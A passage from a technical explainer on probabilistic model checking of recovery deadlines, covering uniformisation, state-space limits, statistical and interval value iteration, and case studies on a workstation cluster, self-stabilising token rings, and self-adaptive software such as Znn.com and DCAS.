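To compute these probabilities, the checker converts the CTMC into a discrete chain by uniformisation. It picks a rate q at least as large as the total rate out of any state. The discrete chain takes steps at random times, on average q per unit of time. At each step it either moves to another state or stays where it is, and it is more likely to stay in a state with a low exit rate.

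Let Q be the matrix that holds the rates, with each state's total exit rate, negated, on the diagonal, and let I be the identity matrix. The transition matrix of the ticking chain is P = I + Q/q, and the probabilities after time t are:

```
Π(t) = Σ (i = 0, 1, 2, …)  e^(−qt) (qt)^i / i!  ·  P^i
```

An entry of Π(t) is the probability of being in one state at time t after starting in another. The factor before P^i is the Poisson probability of exactly i ticks in time t, and P^i gives the transition probabilities over those i ticks. To answer a deadline question, the checker makes the target states absorbing, so that being in OK at time t means having reached it by then. If the formula forbids some states on the way, the checker makes those absorbing too.

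The sum is infinite, but the Poisson weights become negligible far from qt on either side. The slides recommend Fox and Glynn's technique for choosing where to cut the sum off. For the refund agent, q is 7.5 per minute, so a deadline of 90 minutes corresponds to 675 ticks on average, and nearly all the weight lies between 550 and 800. The checker therefore multiplies the matrix by a vector about 800 times, compared with four times for the original model. Most of these ticks leave the agent waiting in HELP. The amount of computation depends on the fastest rate multiplied by the deadline, so a model that mixes seconds with hours takes a lot of computation even if it has only four states.

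The slides also include an example of a queue that holds up to three jobs, with jobs arriving at rate 3/2 and leaving at rate 3. The queue is required to fill up within 7.5 time units with probability above 0.65. The probability is 0.6482 when the queue starts empty, so the check fails by less than 0.002. The check passes from each of the other three starting states.

#### Waiting times that are not exponential

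The waiting times in a CTMC are exponentially distributed, which is the only continuous distribution without memory. If a person takes an hour on average to answer and fifty minutes have passed, the expected remaining wait is still an hour. That may be about right for an overworked support desk, but not for someone who always answers within forty minutes. The modeller can get closer by splitting the wait into stages, each of which adds a state to the model. For example, three stages averaging twenty minutes each keep the mean at an hour but make very short and very long waits rarer. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, exponential delays can approximate any distribution as closely as the modeller likes.

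Timeouts are harder to handle this way, because a timeout of exactly 30 seconds has no randomness. Probabilistic timed automata (PTAs) suit them better. A PTA is an MDP with clocks that all run at the same speed. Its transitions can test and reset these clocks. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a sender on a faulty channel, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. After a failure, the sender waits 3 to 5 time units before trying again, and it gives up once more than 4 units have passed in total.

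The sender can wait for any time within that range, and the model assigns no probabilities to these choices. If the sender retries as soon as it can, it gets a second attempt and fails with probability 0.01. If it waits longer than 4 units, it runs out of time and fails with probability 0.1, which is therefore the maximum probability of failure. Replacing the range with its average of 4 would have given 0.01, because a retry at exactly 4 units is still in time.

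One way to check a PTA is to restrict its clocks to whole numbers, which turns the model into an ordinary MDP. This digital-clocks method doesn't allow strict comparisons such as "less than 5", and it needs a lot of computation when clock values cover a large range, as they do when a model mixes seconds and hours.

### Too many states

The number of multiplications is rarely the main obstacle. The vectors have one entry per state, and combining components multiplies their numbers of states.

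Suppose ten refund agents share one support person, and an agent in HELP has to wait while that person is busy with another. The agents then affect each other's recovery times, so they have to be modeled together. With four states per agent, ten agents have 4^10 combined states, or about a million, and fourteen have about 268 million. Extra requirements also add states. For example, a counter that checks whether an agent stays recovered for ten steps can multiply the number of states by ten.

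PRISM's default engine stores two to four 8-byte numbers for each state. Its manual gives a limit of between 10^7 and 10^8 states on a typical PC, so a model with thirteen agents may just fit, but one with fourteen is too large.

If the agents were independent, the model checker would not need to combine them, because the single-agent result would hold for each. If the agents interact but are identical, it can often track how many are in each state rather than which ones. Ten agents then have 286 combinations instead of a million. This is called symmetry reduction, one of several methods that shrink a model without changing the answer.

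Symbolic storage, by contrast, keeps all the states but represents them compactly. PRISM can store the transition matrix as a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD), a graph in which each path follows the bits of the present and next state and ends at the transition probability. Merging identical parts of the graph means that a repeated pattern is stored only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers used this technique to build Markov chains with more than 10^10 states for the Bluetooth protocol.

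According to PRISM's manual, the purely symbolic engine often performs poorly when the model or the computed results contain many distinct probabilities. It suits a protocol in which each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost, but not a model in which every transition has its own probability estimated from traces. PRISM's default engine is a compromise that stores the matrix symbolically and the results in ordinary arrays, so the memory needed for the arrays limits the size of the model it can handle.

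Abstraction goes further and merges states that aren't equivalent, so the checker can compute only a lower and an upper bound on the probability. Kwiatkowska and Parker treat the merging as a game, in which one player decides which of the merged states the system is in and the other makes the system's own choices. If the bounds are too far apart, the tool splits some of the merged states and recomputes the bounds. One case they report is a recovery problem. A self-stabilising protocol returns to a legitimate configuration from any starting point, and the query was the minimum probability that it does so within time T. The full MDP had 1,048,575 states and the abstraction had 627.

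Bounds on the probability are often enough to check a recovery requirement. If the probability of recovering within the deadline must be at least 0.9, and the model checker shows that it lies between 0.91 and 0.97, the model meets the requirement.

### Simulating the model instead

Statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs, so it doesn't need to build the state space. The number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of states.

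One of the methods in PRISM uses a formula that fixes the number of runs in advance. For the estimate to be within ε of the true probability, except with probability at most δ, it needs

```
N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

runs. The refund agent's probability of recovering within 4 steps is 0.90625, only 0.00625 above the threshold. To tell them apart reliably, ε should be about half that gap. With δ = 0.05, N is then about 189,000. At a deadline of 5 steps the gap is 0.020, and about 18,000 runs are enough. Halving the gap quadruples the work, so the cost is highest in the borderline cases where a team most wants an answer.

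The formula is conservative because it ignores how much the results vary from run to run. PRISM's confidence-interval methods estimate this variation from the samples, and for the 4-step deadline they would need about 33,000 runs for the same precision at 95% confidence. A third approach, the sequential probability ratio test, draws runs until there is strong enough evidence that the probability is above or below the threshold, so the number of runs isn't fixed in advance. The user has to specify an indifference region around the threshold, and the requested error rates are not guaranteed if the true probability lies inside it.

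Sampling is inefficient for estimating very small probabilities. Showing with the formula above that an irreversible failure has a probability of around one in a million would require an ε of about 10^−6, which makes N nearly two trillion. The backward recursion needs no more multiplications for a rare event than for a common one.

Simulation also has trouble with choices, because a random run of an MDP isn't defined until there is a rule for making them. PRISM picks each available action with equal probability and displays a warning. For the agent that can retry or escalate, this gives 0.880 at T = 4, which is neither the minimum (0.875) nor the maximum (0.906). It is the result for an agent that chooses at random, but someone who missed the warning might think it describes the agent they are about to deploy. A team that has already settled on a strategy can avoid the problem by simulating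 the Markov chain which that strategy produces.

### When has the calculation gone on long enough?

The checker answers a step-bounded query in exactly T backward steps. An "eventually" query has no deadline, so the recursion has no last step. The checker could solve the equations directly, as we did above to get 14/15, but for large models the tools mostly use value iteration, which repeats the same backward recursion until the values barely change. For an MDP, the values approach the true probability from below and may never reach it exactly.

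The model checker usually stops when the values from two successive iterations differ by less than a tolerance, which is 10^−6 by default in PRISM. In an example by Kwiatkowska and Parker, the iteration stops after 21 steps with 0.933332, close to the true value of 14/15. The error in that example halves at each step, so a small change means a small error. More generally, if each step multiplies the error by r, the remaining error is r/(1−r) times the last change. That multiplier is 1 for r = 0.5 but 9,999 for r = 0.9999.

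In the refund agent, a slow human response is enough to make plain value iteration stop too early. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second, and a person takes three days on average to respond, then rescues the task in nine cases out of ten. In the other case, the task is LOST. The true probability of eventual recovery from DEGRADED is 0.92. The computed values approach 0.8 within a few iterations, while the contribution from HELP grows by less than a ten-millionth per iteration. If the tool tests for an absolute change below 10^−6, it stops after 11 iterations and reports 0.800.

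The value 0.800 is the probability that the agent recovers within 11 steps, or about one second. The error is treating it as the probability of recovery with no time limit. PRISM's default stopping test would help here because it measures relative change, and the value of HELP is still growing by a sizeable fraction of itself with each iteration. The calculation would reach the default limit of 10,000 iterations and end with an error message, which is much better than a wrong number. Before iterating, PRISM also searches the graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. If the person always succeeded in the end, this search would set HELP to 1 and avoid the problem.

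Neither safeguard is a guarantee, and for a long time the tools had none. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls it surprising that until about a decade ago, value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds, with no sound rule for stopping. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the earlier stopping rules as best-effort solutions. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) also says that standard value iteration does not guarantee the precision of its result, and illustrates this by running it in both PRISM and Storm on a small MDP.

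Two groups independently found the fix, now usually called interval iteration. The checker runs a second calculation that starts from 1 instead of 0 and approaches the true value from above. It stops when the two results are close enough. For the original refund agent, the upper bound on eventual recovery goes from 1 to 0.95 and then to 0.9375, so two iterations are enough to prove that no deadline can give a recovery probability of 0.95. For the agent with the slow person, the bounds after 11 iterations are 0.800 and 0.933, so the user can see that the calculation isn't finished. Closing that gap with plain iteration would still take millions of steps.

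*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) shows how to compare the two bounds with a threshold. A state counts as satisfying the requirement only if every value between its lower and upper bounds satisfies it. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the checker has to continue computing until the threshold falls outside them, or report that it can't decide.

In an MDP the upper bound can get stuck. Suppose the agent can retry or wait in DEGRADED, but cannot escalate. Waiting leaves the agent where it is, so the value of waiting equals the current upper bound for DEGRADED, which starts at 1. The bound therefore stays at 1 at every iteration, although an agent that waits forever never recovers and the true maximum is 0.933. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the standard solution: find the sets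 of states in which the agent can remain forever and collapse each into a single state. Only the actions that lead out of the set remain, and the bounds converge again. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) uses similar methods to extend the two-sided calculation to games in which the players move at the same time and the exact value can be irrational.

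Expected-time queries have the same stopping problem, and an expected time also has no natural maximum to use as the starting upper bound. *Sound Value Iteration* describes how to extend interval iteration to these queries. PRISM uses interval iteration only if the user switches it on with `-intervaliter`. PRISM also has an exact mode (`-exact`), which avoids rounding and would return 14/15 for the original agent, but it only works for relatively small models.

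For a recovery requirement with a deadline in steps, the only numerical error is the rounding of ordinary computer arithmetic, which matters only if the probability lies almost exactly on the threshold. The requirement `P>=0.875 [ F<=3 "ok" ]` would be such a case, since the true probability is exactly 0.875 and a rounding error in the sixteenth digit could turn a pass into a failure. For deadlines in continuous time, cutting off the Poisson sum adds an error, but the user can choose its size beforehand.

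## What has been found for computer systems that repair themselves?

A model of a fault-tolerant computer system can match the real system much more closely than the four-state model matches the refund agent, because the system's designers decided which parts it has, how they connect and what happens when one breaks. Researchers have used PRISM to check recovery in two such systems: a cluster of workstations with a repair unit, and rings of processes that correct their own errors.

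### A cluster with one repair unit

Boudewijn Haverkort, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen described the cluster in *On the Use of Model Checking Techniques for Quantitative Dependability Evaluation* (2000). Engineers already had easy-to-use tools for building Markov models of dependability, but specifying what to compute from the models was still cumbersome. The paper proposed specifying this in CSL, the logic for continuous time.

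The cluster has two groups of N workstations. Each group has its own switch, and a backbone connects the switches. Any of these parts can break, and a single repair unit fixes them one at a time. The model file, PRISM's *Workstation cluster* (2000), uses these average times:

| Part | Time to failure | Repair time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workstation | 500 hours | 30 minutes |
| Switch | 4,000 hours | 4 hours |
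| Backbone | 5,000 hours | 8 hours |

Each repair follows an inspection of about six minutes. If several kinds of part are waiting, an inspection starts for each in the model, and the unit repairs the one whose inspection finishes first, so the choice is effectively random.

PRISM's *Workstation Cluster* defines two levels of service. Premium service requires at least N working workstations that can reach each other, and minimum service requires three quarters of that number. The cluster has 2N workstations, so it can lose half of them and still provide premium service, as long as the switches and backbone work.

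The model has 276 states for N = 2 workstations per group and 9,465,876 for N = 512. For each group, it records only how many workstations are working, so doubling N roughly quadruples the number of states. Researchers still use the cluster as a test case. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (2025) includes the N = 4 version, which has 820 states.

Without a deadline, the cluster eventually returns to premium service with probability 1 from any starting state, at every size up to N = 512. The model has no counterpart to LOST, because every broken part can be repaired and every repair succeeds.

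#### Three recovery queries

PRISM also lists queries with a deadline of T hours. In the filter notation used earlier, three of them are:

```
filter(min, P=? [ F<=T "premium" ], "minimum")
filter(min, P=? [ "minimum" U<=T "premium" ], "minimum")
filter(max, P=? [ !"minimum" U>=T "minimum" ], !"minimum")
```

The query with `F<=T` gives the probability of reaching premium service within T hours from the least favourable state with minimum service. The version with `"minimum" U` also requires service to stay at or above the minimum until then.

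In one state with N = 4, the left switch is under repair and one workstation on the right is broken. The three remaining workstations on the right are just enough for minimum service, and premium service returns once the switch is repaired. But if another workstation on the right or the right switch fails first, service drops below the minimum. Under the model's rates, the probability of this is about 2.4%. The stricter query therefore cannot give more than about 0.976 from this state, however long the deadline, whereas the other query approaches 1 as the deadline grows.

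The query with `U>=T` gives the probability that the cluster needs at least T hours to return to minimum service. It works because the cluster always recovers eventually. The same query would be misleading for the refund agent, which has a 0.094 probability of missing the 4-step deadline but only a 0.027 probability of first returning to OK at step 5 or later. The difference comes from incidents that end in LOST, which never satisfy the "until" because the agent never returns to OK. For a system that might never recover, it's safer to compute the probability of recovering in time and subtract it from 1.

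#### How the repair unit limits recovery

With only one repair unit, recovery time depends on what else is broken and on what the unit is already doing. If both switches are down and all the workstations work, there is no service until either switch is repaired. If the unit has just started on a switch, the probability that the outage lasts more than eight hours is e^(−2), or 0.135. A second repair unit working on the other switch would cut this to 0.018.

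If the backbone is down as well and the unit has just started repairing it, the unit has to finish that repair, which doesn't restore any service, before it can turn to a switch. The probability of an outage longer than eight hours then rises to 0.60 (ignoring the few minutes of inspection). If the unit instead picks one of the three parts at random, the probability is 0.29. A rule that switches are repaired first would bring it back down to 0.135 without new equipment or faster repairs. Engineers can test such a rule in the model before changing the system, which is probably the most practical use of this kind of study.

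In a large cluster, the repair unit's capacity also becomes a problem. With N = 512 there are 1,024 workstations, and if all of them are working, about two fail every hour. The unit can repair only about 1.8 an hour, so a backlog builds up until failures and repairs balance, with roughly 115 workstations out of order. Premium service needs only 512 working workstations, so users may not notice. But if every workstation is down, getting back to minimum service takes about eleven days on average, compared with less than two hours for N = 4.

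These extreme starting states are rare. At the model's rates, the second switch fails while the first is still down about once in 220 years, and it's much rarer for the backbone to be down too. The `min` and `max` filters report the value for the worst reachable state, however rare it is, which is right for a guarantee that has to hold whatever has happened. To find how long a typical outage lasts, an operator would instead weight each starting state by how often outages begin there.

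Even a model based on a design simplifies it, sometimes in ways that directly affect recovery. In *Automated Performance and Dependability Evaluation Using Model Checking*, Baier, Haverkort and colleagues (2002) model a computer with three processors and a voter that takes the majority result. The computer works if the voter and at least two processors work. In the model, repairing the voter makes the whole system as good as new, including any broken processors.

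Suppose each repair takes an hour on average. If all three processors are broken, the computer needs two repairs, or about two hours, before it works again. If the voter then breaks too, a single repair fixes everything in the model, so the additional failure halves the expected recovery time. That may be accurate if the technician who replaces the voter also replaces the processors. Otherwise, the model underestimates recovery time in the states that a recovery check is supposed to cover.

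### Rings that recover from any state

Self-stabilising algorithms return a network to a legal state from any starting point, without the repair unit that the workstation cluster needs. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1974. It suits faults that corrupt the memory of some processes but leave the program intact, since nobody can list in advance every state that such a fault might produce.

The standard example is a token ring, a circle of processes in which each process may use a shared resource only while it holds a token. A state with exactly one token is legal. If a fault creates extra tokens, two processes might use the resource at once, so the algorithm must remove the extras.

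#### Herman's algorithm

Ted Herman's 1990 algorithm gives each process one bit. The number of processes is odd, and they all act at the same time. A process has a token if its bit equals its left neighbour's. At each step, a process with a token sets its bit to 0 or 1 at random, and a process without one copies its left neighbour's bit. In effect, each token stays where it is or moves to the next process with equal probability, and two tokens that meet both disappear.

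The tokens can't all disappear, because their number is always odd. The bits change value an even number of times around the ring, since the ring ends at the bit where it started. The number of processes is odd, so an odd number of neighbouring pairs have equal bits, and each of these pairs marks a token.

A ring of three processes can be solved by hand. It has eight states, and only 000 and 111, which have three tokens each, are illegal. From either one, every process picks a random bit, so all eight states are equally likely next. Six of them are legal, so the ring recovers with probability 3/4 at each step. It takes 4/3 steps on average to recover, and recovers within two steps with probability 15/16.

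#### Israeli and Jalfon's algorithm

In Amos Israeli and Marc Jalfon's algorithm, also from 1990, only one process acts at a time. A scheduler picks a process that holds a token, and that process passes the token left or right with equal probability. When two tokens meet, they merge into one. The scheduler can pick among the processes with tokens in any way, so the model is an MDP, and a recovery guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible schedule.

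PRISM uses this query for the deadline:

```
Pmin=? [ F<=K "stable" {"init"}{min} ]
```

The part in braces is an older notation for a filter, so the minimum is taken over starting states as well as schedules. The starting states here include every arrangement with at least one token. The result is the minimum probability of recovering within K steps, whatever the fault did and however the scheduler behaves afterwards.

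In a ring of four processes with three tokens, the probability of recovering within three steps depends on the schedule. If the scheduler picks the middle token first, that token always merges with a neighbour, and the ring recovers in time with probability 0.5. Another scheduler picks an outer token first. If that token moves away instead of merging, the scheduler picks the middle one next, which leaves too little time to recover. Under this scheduler, the probability is 0.25.

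PRISM found that both algorithms recover with probability 1 in every ring tested, up to 21 processes. For Israeli and Jalfon's algorithm, it also computed the longest expected recovery time over all starting states and schedules:

| Processes | States | Longest expected time (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 45 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 105 |
| 21 | 2,097,151 | 210 |

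Recovery is always slowest when every process starts with a token. The times in the table all equal N(N−1)/2. They only suggest that this formula holds for every ring, but a short proof confirms it.

The gaps between neighbouring tokens add up to N. V is the sum of the products of every pair of gaps. When a token with gaps a and b on either side moves, the gaps become either a+1 and b−1 or a−1 and b+1. Because a+b stays the same, V changes only through the product ab, which becomes either ab − a + b − 1 or ab + a − b − 1. The average of the two is ab − 1.

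So V falls by exactly 1 per step on average, whichever token the scheduler picks. When one token remains, there is only one gap and V is 0. The expected recovery time therefore equals V at the start. If every process starts with a token, all N gaps are 1 and V is the number of pairs, N(N−1)/2, which is its largest possible value.

The proof covers rings of any size and shows that the scheduler can't change the expected recovery time. From three tokens in the ring of four, the expected time is 5 steps under every schedule. The probability of recovering within three steps, however, can be 0.25 or 0.5 depending on the schedule, so we still need the `Pmin` query to check a deadline.

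### Checking ten rings and proving a theorem

The worst case for Herman's algorithm is much harder to find because all the tokens move at once. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan showed in 2005 that with three tokens at distances a, b and c, the expected recovery time is 4abc/N. This is largest when the tokens are evenly spaced, at (4/27)N², or about 0.148N². They conjectured that no starting state has a longer expected recovery time, however many tokens it has.

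A ring that starts with three evenly spaced tokens can take longer to recover than one that starts with 21, even though it has to get rid of only two tokens rather than 20. Three evenly spaced tokens are as far apart as three tokens can be. In a crowded ring, neighbouring tokens soon meet, and when only three are left, they are often closer together than that.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, used PRISM to check the conjecture for the ten odd ring sizes from 3 to 21. They computed the largest expected recovery time over all starting states, and the conjecture held for all ten sizes. With 21 processes, the largest expected time was 65.3 steps starting from three tokens, 63.2 from five and 61.2 from seven. The best proven upper bound at the time was about 0.64N² steps for N processes, or 282 steps for this ring.

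Random testing would probably have missed the worst case, which is three evenly spaced tokens. With 21 processes there are 2,097,152 starting states, and only 14 of them have this arrangement (seven positions around the ring, with two bit patterns for each). A tester choosing states at random would hit one about once in 150,000 attempts, and would then need many runs from that state to estimate its mean recovery time. PRISM computes the expected time from every state anyway, so finding the largest takes almost no extra computation.

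A bound on the mean recovery time that holds from every starting state also gives a deadline. Since the mean is never more than about 65.3 steps, Markov's inequality implies that the ring fails to recover within 207 steps with probability at most 0.316. The same bound applies to the next 207 steps, whatever state the ring is in by then. The probability of failing both times is therefore at most 0.316², so the ring recovers within 414 steps with probability at least 0.9. This estimate is crude, and a query with `F<=K` would give a shorter deadline. A mean measured from one starting state would not be enough for this argument, because after 207 steps the ring could be in a state from which recovery takes longer on average.

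#### Where small rings are misleading

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also tried a biased coin, which sets a bit to 0 with a probability other than 0.5. The fair coin gives the shortest worst-case time in rings of up to nine processes, but a biased coin is better with 11. With 15, the best bias they tried cuts the worst-case time from 33.3 steps to 30.4. Three evenly spaced tokens are also no longer always the worst start.

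The improvement from a biased coin depends on whether the coin sets the bit or decides whether to pass the token. The two are equivalent only when the coin is fair, because setting a bit to 0 can mean either keeping the token or passing it on, depending on the bit's present value. When the coin decides whether to pass the token, a fair coin is best in all the rings compared. In the 15-process ring, the bias that gives 30.4 steps when the coin sets the bit gives 43.3 steps when it decides whether to pass the token. An engineer who chose that bias by modelling the first version but built the second would get a slower ring than with a fair coin.

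#### The general proof

Ten successful checks cannot rule out a counterexample in a ring of 23 processes. According to the instructions for a PRISM (2015) lab session, the tool can't prove the conjecture, but it can investigate particular values of N. Checking larger models only raises the largest ring size covered. Checking whether the system recovers with probability 1 is easier because the exact transition probabilities don't matter, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues could do this for 31 processes, with over two billion states, in under a second. They pointed out that a complete analysis would need a method that handles an arbitrary number of processes, and called this a very challenging area for future work.

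In *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2016) proved without a model checker's state-by-state search that the expected time is at most (4/27)N² from every starting state, for any ring size N. They mention that others independently found a second proof.

Their proof uses the same idea as the one above for Israeli and Jalfon's algorithm. They look for a quantity V that depends on the gaps between tokens, is never negative, and falls by at least 1 per step on average until the ring recovers. The expected recovery time is then at most the starting value of V.

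Earlier work used a V built from products of three gaps. It gives the exact answer for three tokens, but with more tokens it falls by more than 1 per step, so it starts too high. The resulting bound was about N²/6, or 73.5 steps for 21 processes, compared with the true 65.3. Bruna and colleagues subtracted a term made of products of five gaps, which lowers V for rings with more tokens and leaves it unchanged for three. The hardest part was showing that the new V never exceeds (4/27)N². They say that even slight changes to V make the argument fail.

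The PRISM results are still useful because the theorem covers only the mean recovery time with a fair coin. A team that uses a biased coin, or wants the probability of recovering within 100 steps, has to compute the answer for its own ring. A team with a ring of 15 processes may not need a theorem about all rings, but the check for 15 no longer applies if the team adds more.

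## How has timely recovery been checked in robots and self-adaptive software?

Nobody can write down how a busy website responds to a surge of visitors, or how a robot steered by a neural network behaves near a wall, the way designers can write down the states and transitions they chose for a cluster or a token ring. Researchers have therefore run these websites and robots, recorded what happened, and estimated at least part of the model from the recordings.

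### Disturbing a news website

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration when conditions change, for example by starting another server. *Evaluation of Resilience in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Probabilistic Model-Checking* (Cámara and de Lemos, 2012) proposes deliberately disturbing such software and using a probabilistic model checker to analyse how it responds. *Architecture-based resilience evaluation for self-adaptive systems* (Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues, 2013) describes the method in detail and applies it to Znn.com, an imitation news site with four content servers. A separate program called Rainbow monitors the site and adapts it by starting more servers, which costs money, or switching servers to text-only pages.

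The undesirable state is a response time above one second. To cause it, the team ran the site at low load for a minute, raised the load steeply for five minutes, and then held it at its peak for another five. In some scenarios they also disrupted the adaptation, for instance by crashing a server while Rainbow was starting it. They ran each scenario 30 times and turned the recordings into a Markov chain as follows:

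1. Sample the response time and the running cost once a second.
2. Round the response time to a multiple of 50 milliseconds and the cost to a whole number. Each combination of rounded values that occurs is a state.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows each other state.

They then used two queries, given here in PRISM's syntax with shorter labels:

```
P=? [ F<=10 !"slow" ]
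P=? [ !"costly" U<=10 !"slow" ]
```

The query with `F` gives the probability that the response time is acceptable again within 10 seconds. The query with `U` also requires the running cost to stay below two dollars an hour until then.

The team compared three strategies for Rainbow. "Simple" starts one server and then switches all servers to text. "Smarter" starts one server, adds another if too many visitors still have to wait, and uses text as a last resort. "Sophisticated" starts two servers at once and then reduces quality in proportion to the number of visitors affected. The table shows the probability of recovery within 10 seconds, without the cost limit.

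| Disruption in addition to the load | Simple | Smarter | Sophisticated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| The server being started crashes | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Extra load on the server being started | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Extra load on a different server | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The switch to text fails | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |

An operator who tested only the surge in visitors would choose Sophisticated, which does worst of the three when the new server is overloaded. Cámara and colleagues describe Simple as resilient to increases in load, but its probability of recovery nearly halves when the extra load falls on a different server. The cost limit also affects the ranking, because with no further disruption it lowers Sophisticated's probability of recovery from 0.76 to 0.69 and leaves Simple's at 0.70.

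Smarter recovers more often when a server crashes than when nothing else goes wrong. The team attributes this to Rainbow choosing its actions during the run, so worse conditions can trigger extra measures that also help with the original problem. That is plausible, but with 30 runs per scenario, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

For a plain deadline query, the team could have counted how many of the 30 runs recovered within 10 seconds. The Markov chain combines transitions from all the runs, so it also gives a probability to sequences that no single run followed. This makes better use of a small number of runs, but it assumes that the next state depends only on the current response time and cost. A site that has just switched to text may be about to speed up, yet the chain treats it the same as an equally slow and expensive site that has made no change.

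The results also depend on which disruptions the team included. They rated each candidate by likelihood and impact and kept those that scored high enough. They included a crash of the server being started but excluded a crash of any other server, which they considered very unlikely and marginal in impact. Each probability in the table is therefore conditional on one chosen disruption. To get the probability of recovering from the next disruption, whatever it is, an operator would also need to know how often each disruption occurs, and such field data is rarely available.

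### Built-in adaptation or an external controller?

*Empirical Resilience Evaluation of an Architecture-based Self-Adaptive Software System* (Cámara, Correia and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to DCAS, an industrial product from the company Critical Software that collects readings from equipment such as wind towers and solar panels. Processes called pollers request the readings, and each waits until its device answers or a timeout expires. If many devices are slow, the pollers spend most of their time waiting, and too few readings reach the database. DCAS can then activate more pollers or poll the slow devices less often.

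In the original version, the code that makes these decisions is spread across DCAS's own components. The team compared it with a version in which Rainbow makes the decisions from outside. As an example of a requirement, they give:

```
P≥1 [ G (rpsViolation ⇒ P≥0.9 [ F≤100 dcasCOP ]) ]
```

This has the same form as the refund agent's requirement that every incident have a 0.9 chance of timely recovery. `rpsViolation` means too few readings per second reach the database. `dcasCOP` means enough readings arrive and the number of active pollers is below a limit. Each step is one second.

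Each test began with ten minutes of normal operation. A quarter of the 100 simulated devices then answered two seconds late for ten minutes, before working normally for another twenty. One scenario used 30-second delays instead, which made requests time out. Another eleven combined the two-second delay with the crash of a component or the loss of the database connection. Running each of the thirteen scenarios 30 times on each of two versions of DCAS took 780 runs, or 520 hours.

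The table shows the probability that performance is acceptable again by each deadline, for two of the scenarios. The data requester is the component that requests readings from the devices.

| Deadline | Slow devices: built-in | Slow devices: Rainbow | Data requester also crashes: built-in | Data requester also crashes: Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 s | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
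| 150 s | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 200 s | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 300 s | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 400 s | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Rainbow passes in six of the thirteen scenarios with a threshold of 0.9 and a deadline of 100 seconds, while the built-in version passes in none. Rainbow only just passes when the devices are slow. It fails when the devices are slow and the data requester crashes, although it would pass with another 50 seconds. In six other scenarios, including a database crash, neither version ever recovered. These figures cover only performance, so a run could count as recovered while using more pollers than `dcasCOP` allows.

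Cámara and colleagues give two reasons for Rainbow's advantage. Rainbow measures performance directly at the database, whereas the built-in code detects a problem only once the queue of requests grows. Rainbow also runs outside DCAS, so it keeps working when a component crashes. The built-in code has to restart with the failed component and then run for a while before it stabilises.

The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributes. Engineers could perhaps give the built-in code a direct performance measurement without moving that code into a separate controller. The team considers access to such information a benefit of an external controller, since the built-in code has information only about its own part of the system.

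Timing in this study starts when performance drops, so slow detection worsens the built-in version's result. In the Znn.com study, timing starts only when Rainbow begins to adapt, so the 10-second results leave out the time Rainbow took to detect the problem.

The probability of recovery also depends on when the disturbance ends. If DCAS loses its database connection while the devices are slow, the built-in version's probability of recovery rises from 0.60 at 550 seconds to 0.95 at 600 seconds. The simulated devices returned to normal at about that time, so many of the late recoveries may have had little to do with adaptation. When a deadline is as long as the disturbance, the system may meet it only because the disturbance ended.

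### Giving the controller bad data

The comparison of the two versions didn't cover failures of Rainbow itself, even though an external controller can become a single point of failure. *Robustness-Driven Resilience Evaluation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues, 2015) examined one source of such failures by corrupting the measurements that Rainbow receives from DCAS. The corruptions included sending an empty message, deleting a variable's name, and replacing its value with −1.

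They ran 275 tests, and 152 caused a failure in Rainbow. Nearly all the failures were silent, meaning Rainbow carried on with wrong or outdated values and reported no error. They then repeated each failing case 30 times, with slow devices where the case called for adaptation, and built a Markov chain for each case.

With correct data, DCAS recovered from slow devices within 100 seconds with probability 1. When the queue sizes were corrupted while Rainbow was choosing a plan, the probability fell to between 0 and 0.46, depending on the type of corruption. The number of pollers stayed low in these cases, so Rainbow was apparently not activating the extra pollers that DCAS needed. When the same corruption occurred while Rainbow was carrying out a plan, the probability was between 0.69 and 1.

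When performance readings were corrupted, DCAS still recovered in time with a probability of at least 0.83, but the probability that the number of pollers stayed within its limit for the 100 seconds was only 0.09 to 0.39. Checking only the deadline would have missed this. A team that checks the refund agent may therefore want to limit how many tool calls the agent makes on the way back to OK.

Bad data could also cause an incident. In tests where DCAS was working normally, its performance stayed acceptable for 100 seconds with probability 1 when the data was correct. With corrupted data, this probability was mostly between 0.8 and 1, and 0.6 in the worst case. A recovery requirement doesn't cover such failures, so Cámara and colleagues use a separate formula to limit the probability that the system leaves normal operation within 100 seconds.

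The study covers only failures that appear within a single round of monitoring and adaptation, so it would miss a controller that repeatedly overcorrects, for example by adding too many pollers and then removing too many. The team also notes that DCAS is a production system, but the Rainbow controller they tested was not a production version.

### A robot that gets too close to obstacles

*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) builds a Markov chain from recorded runs of a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) steers the robot to a goal past fixed and moving obstacles. The disturbance is random noise in the robot's sensor readings.

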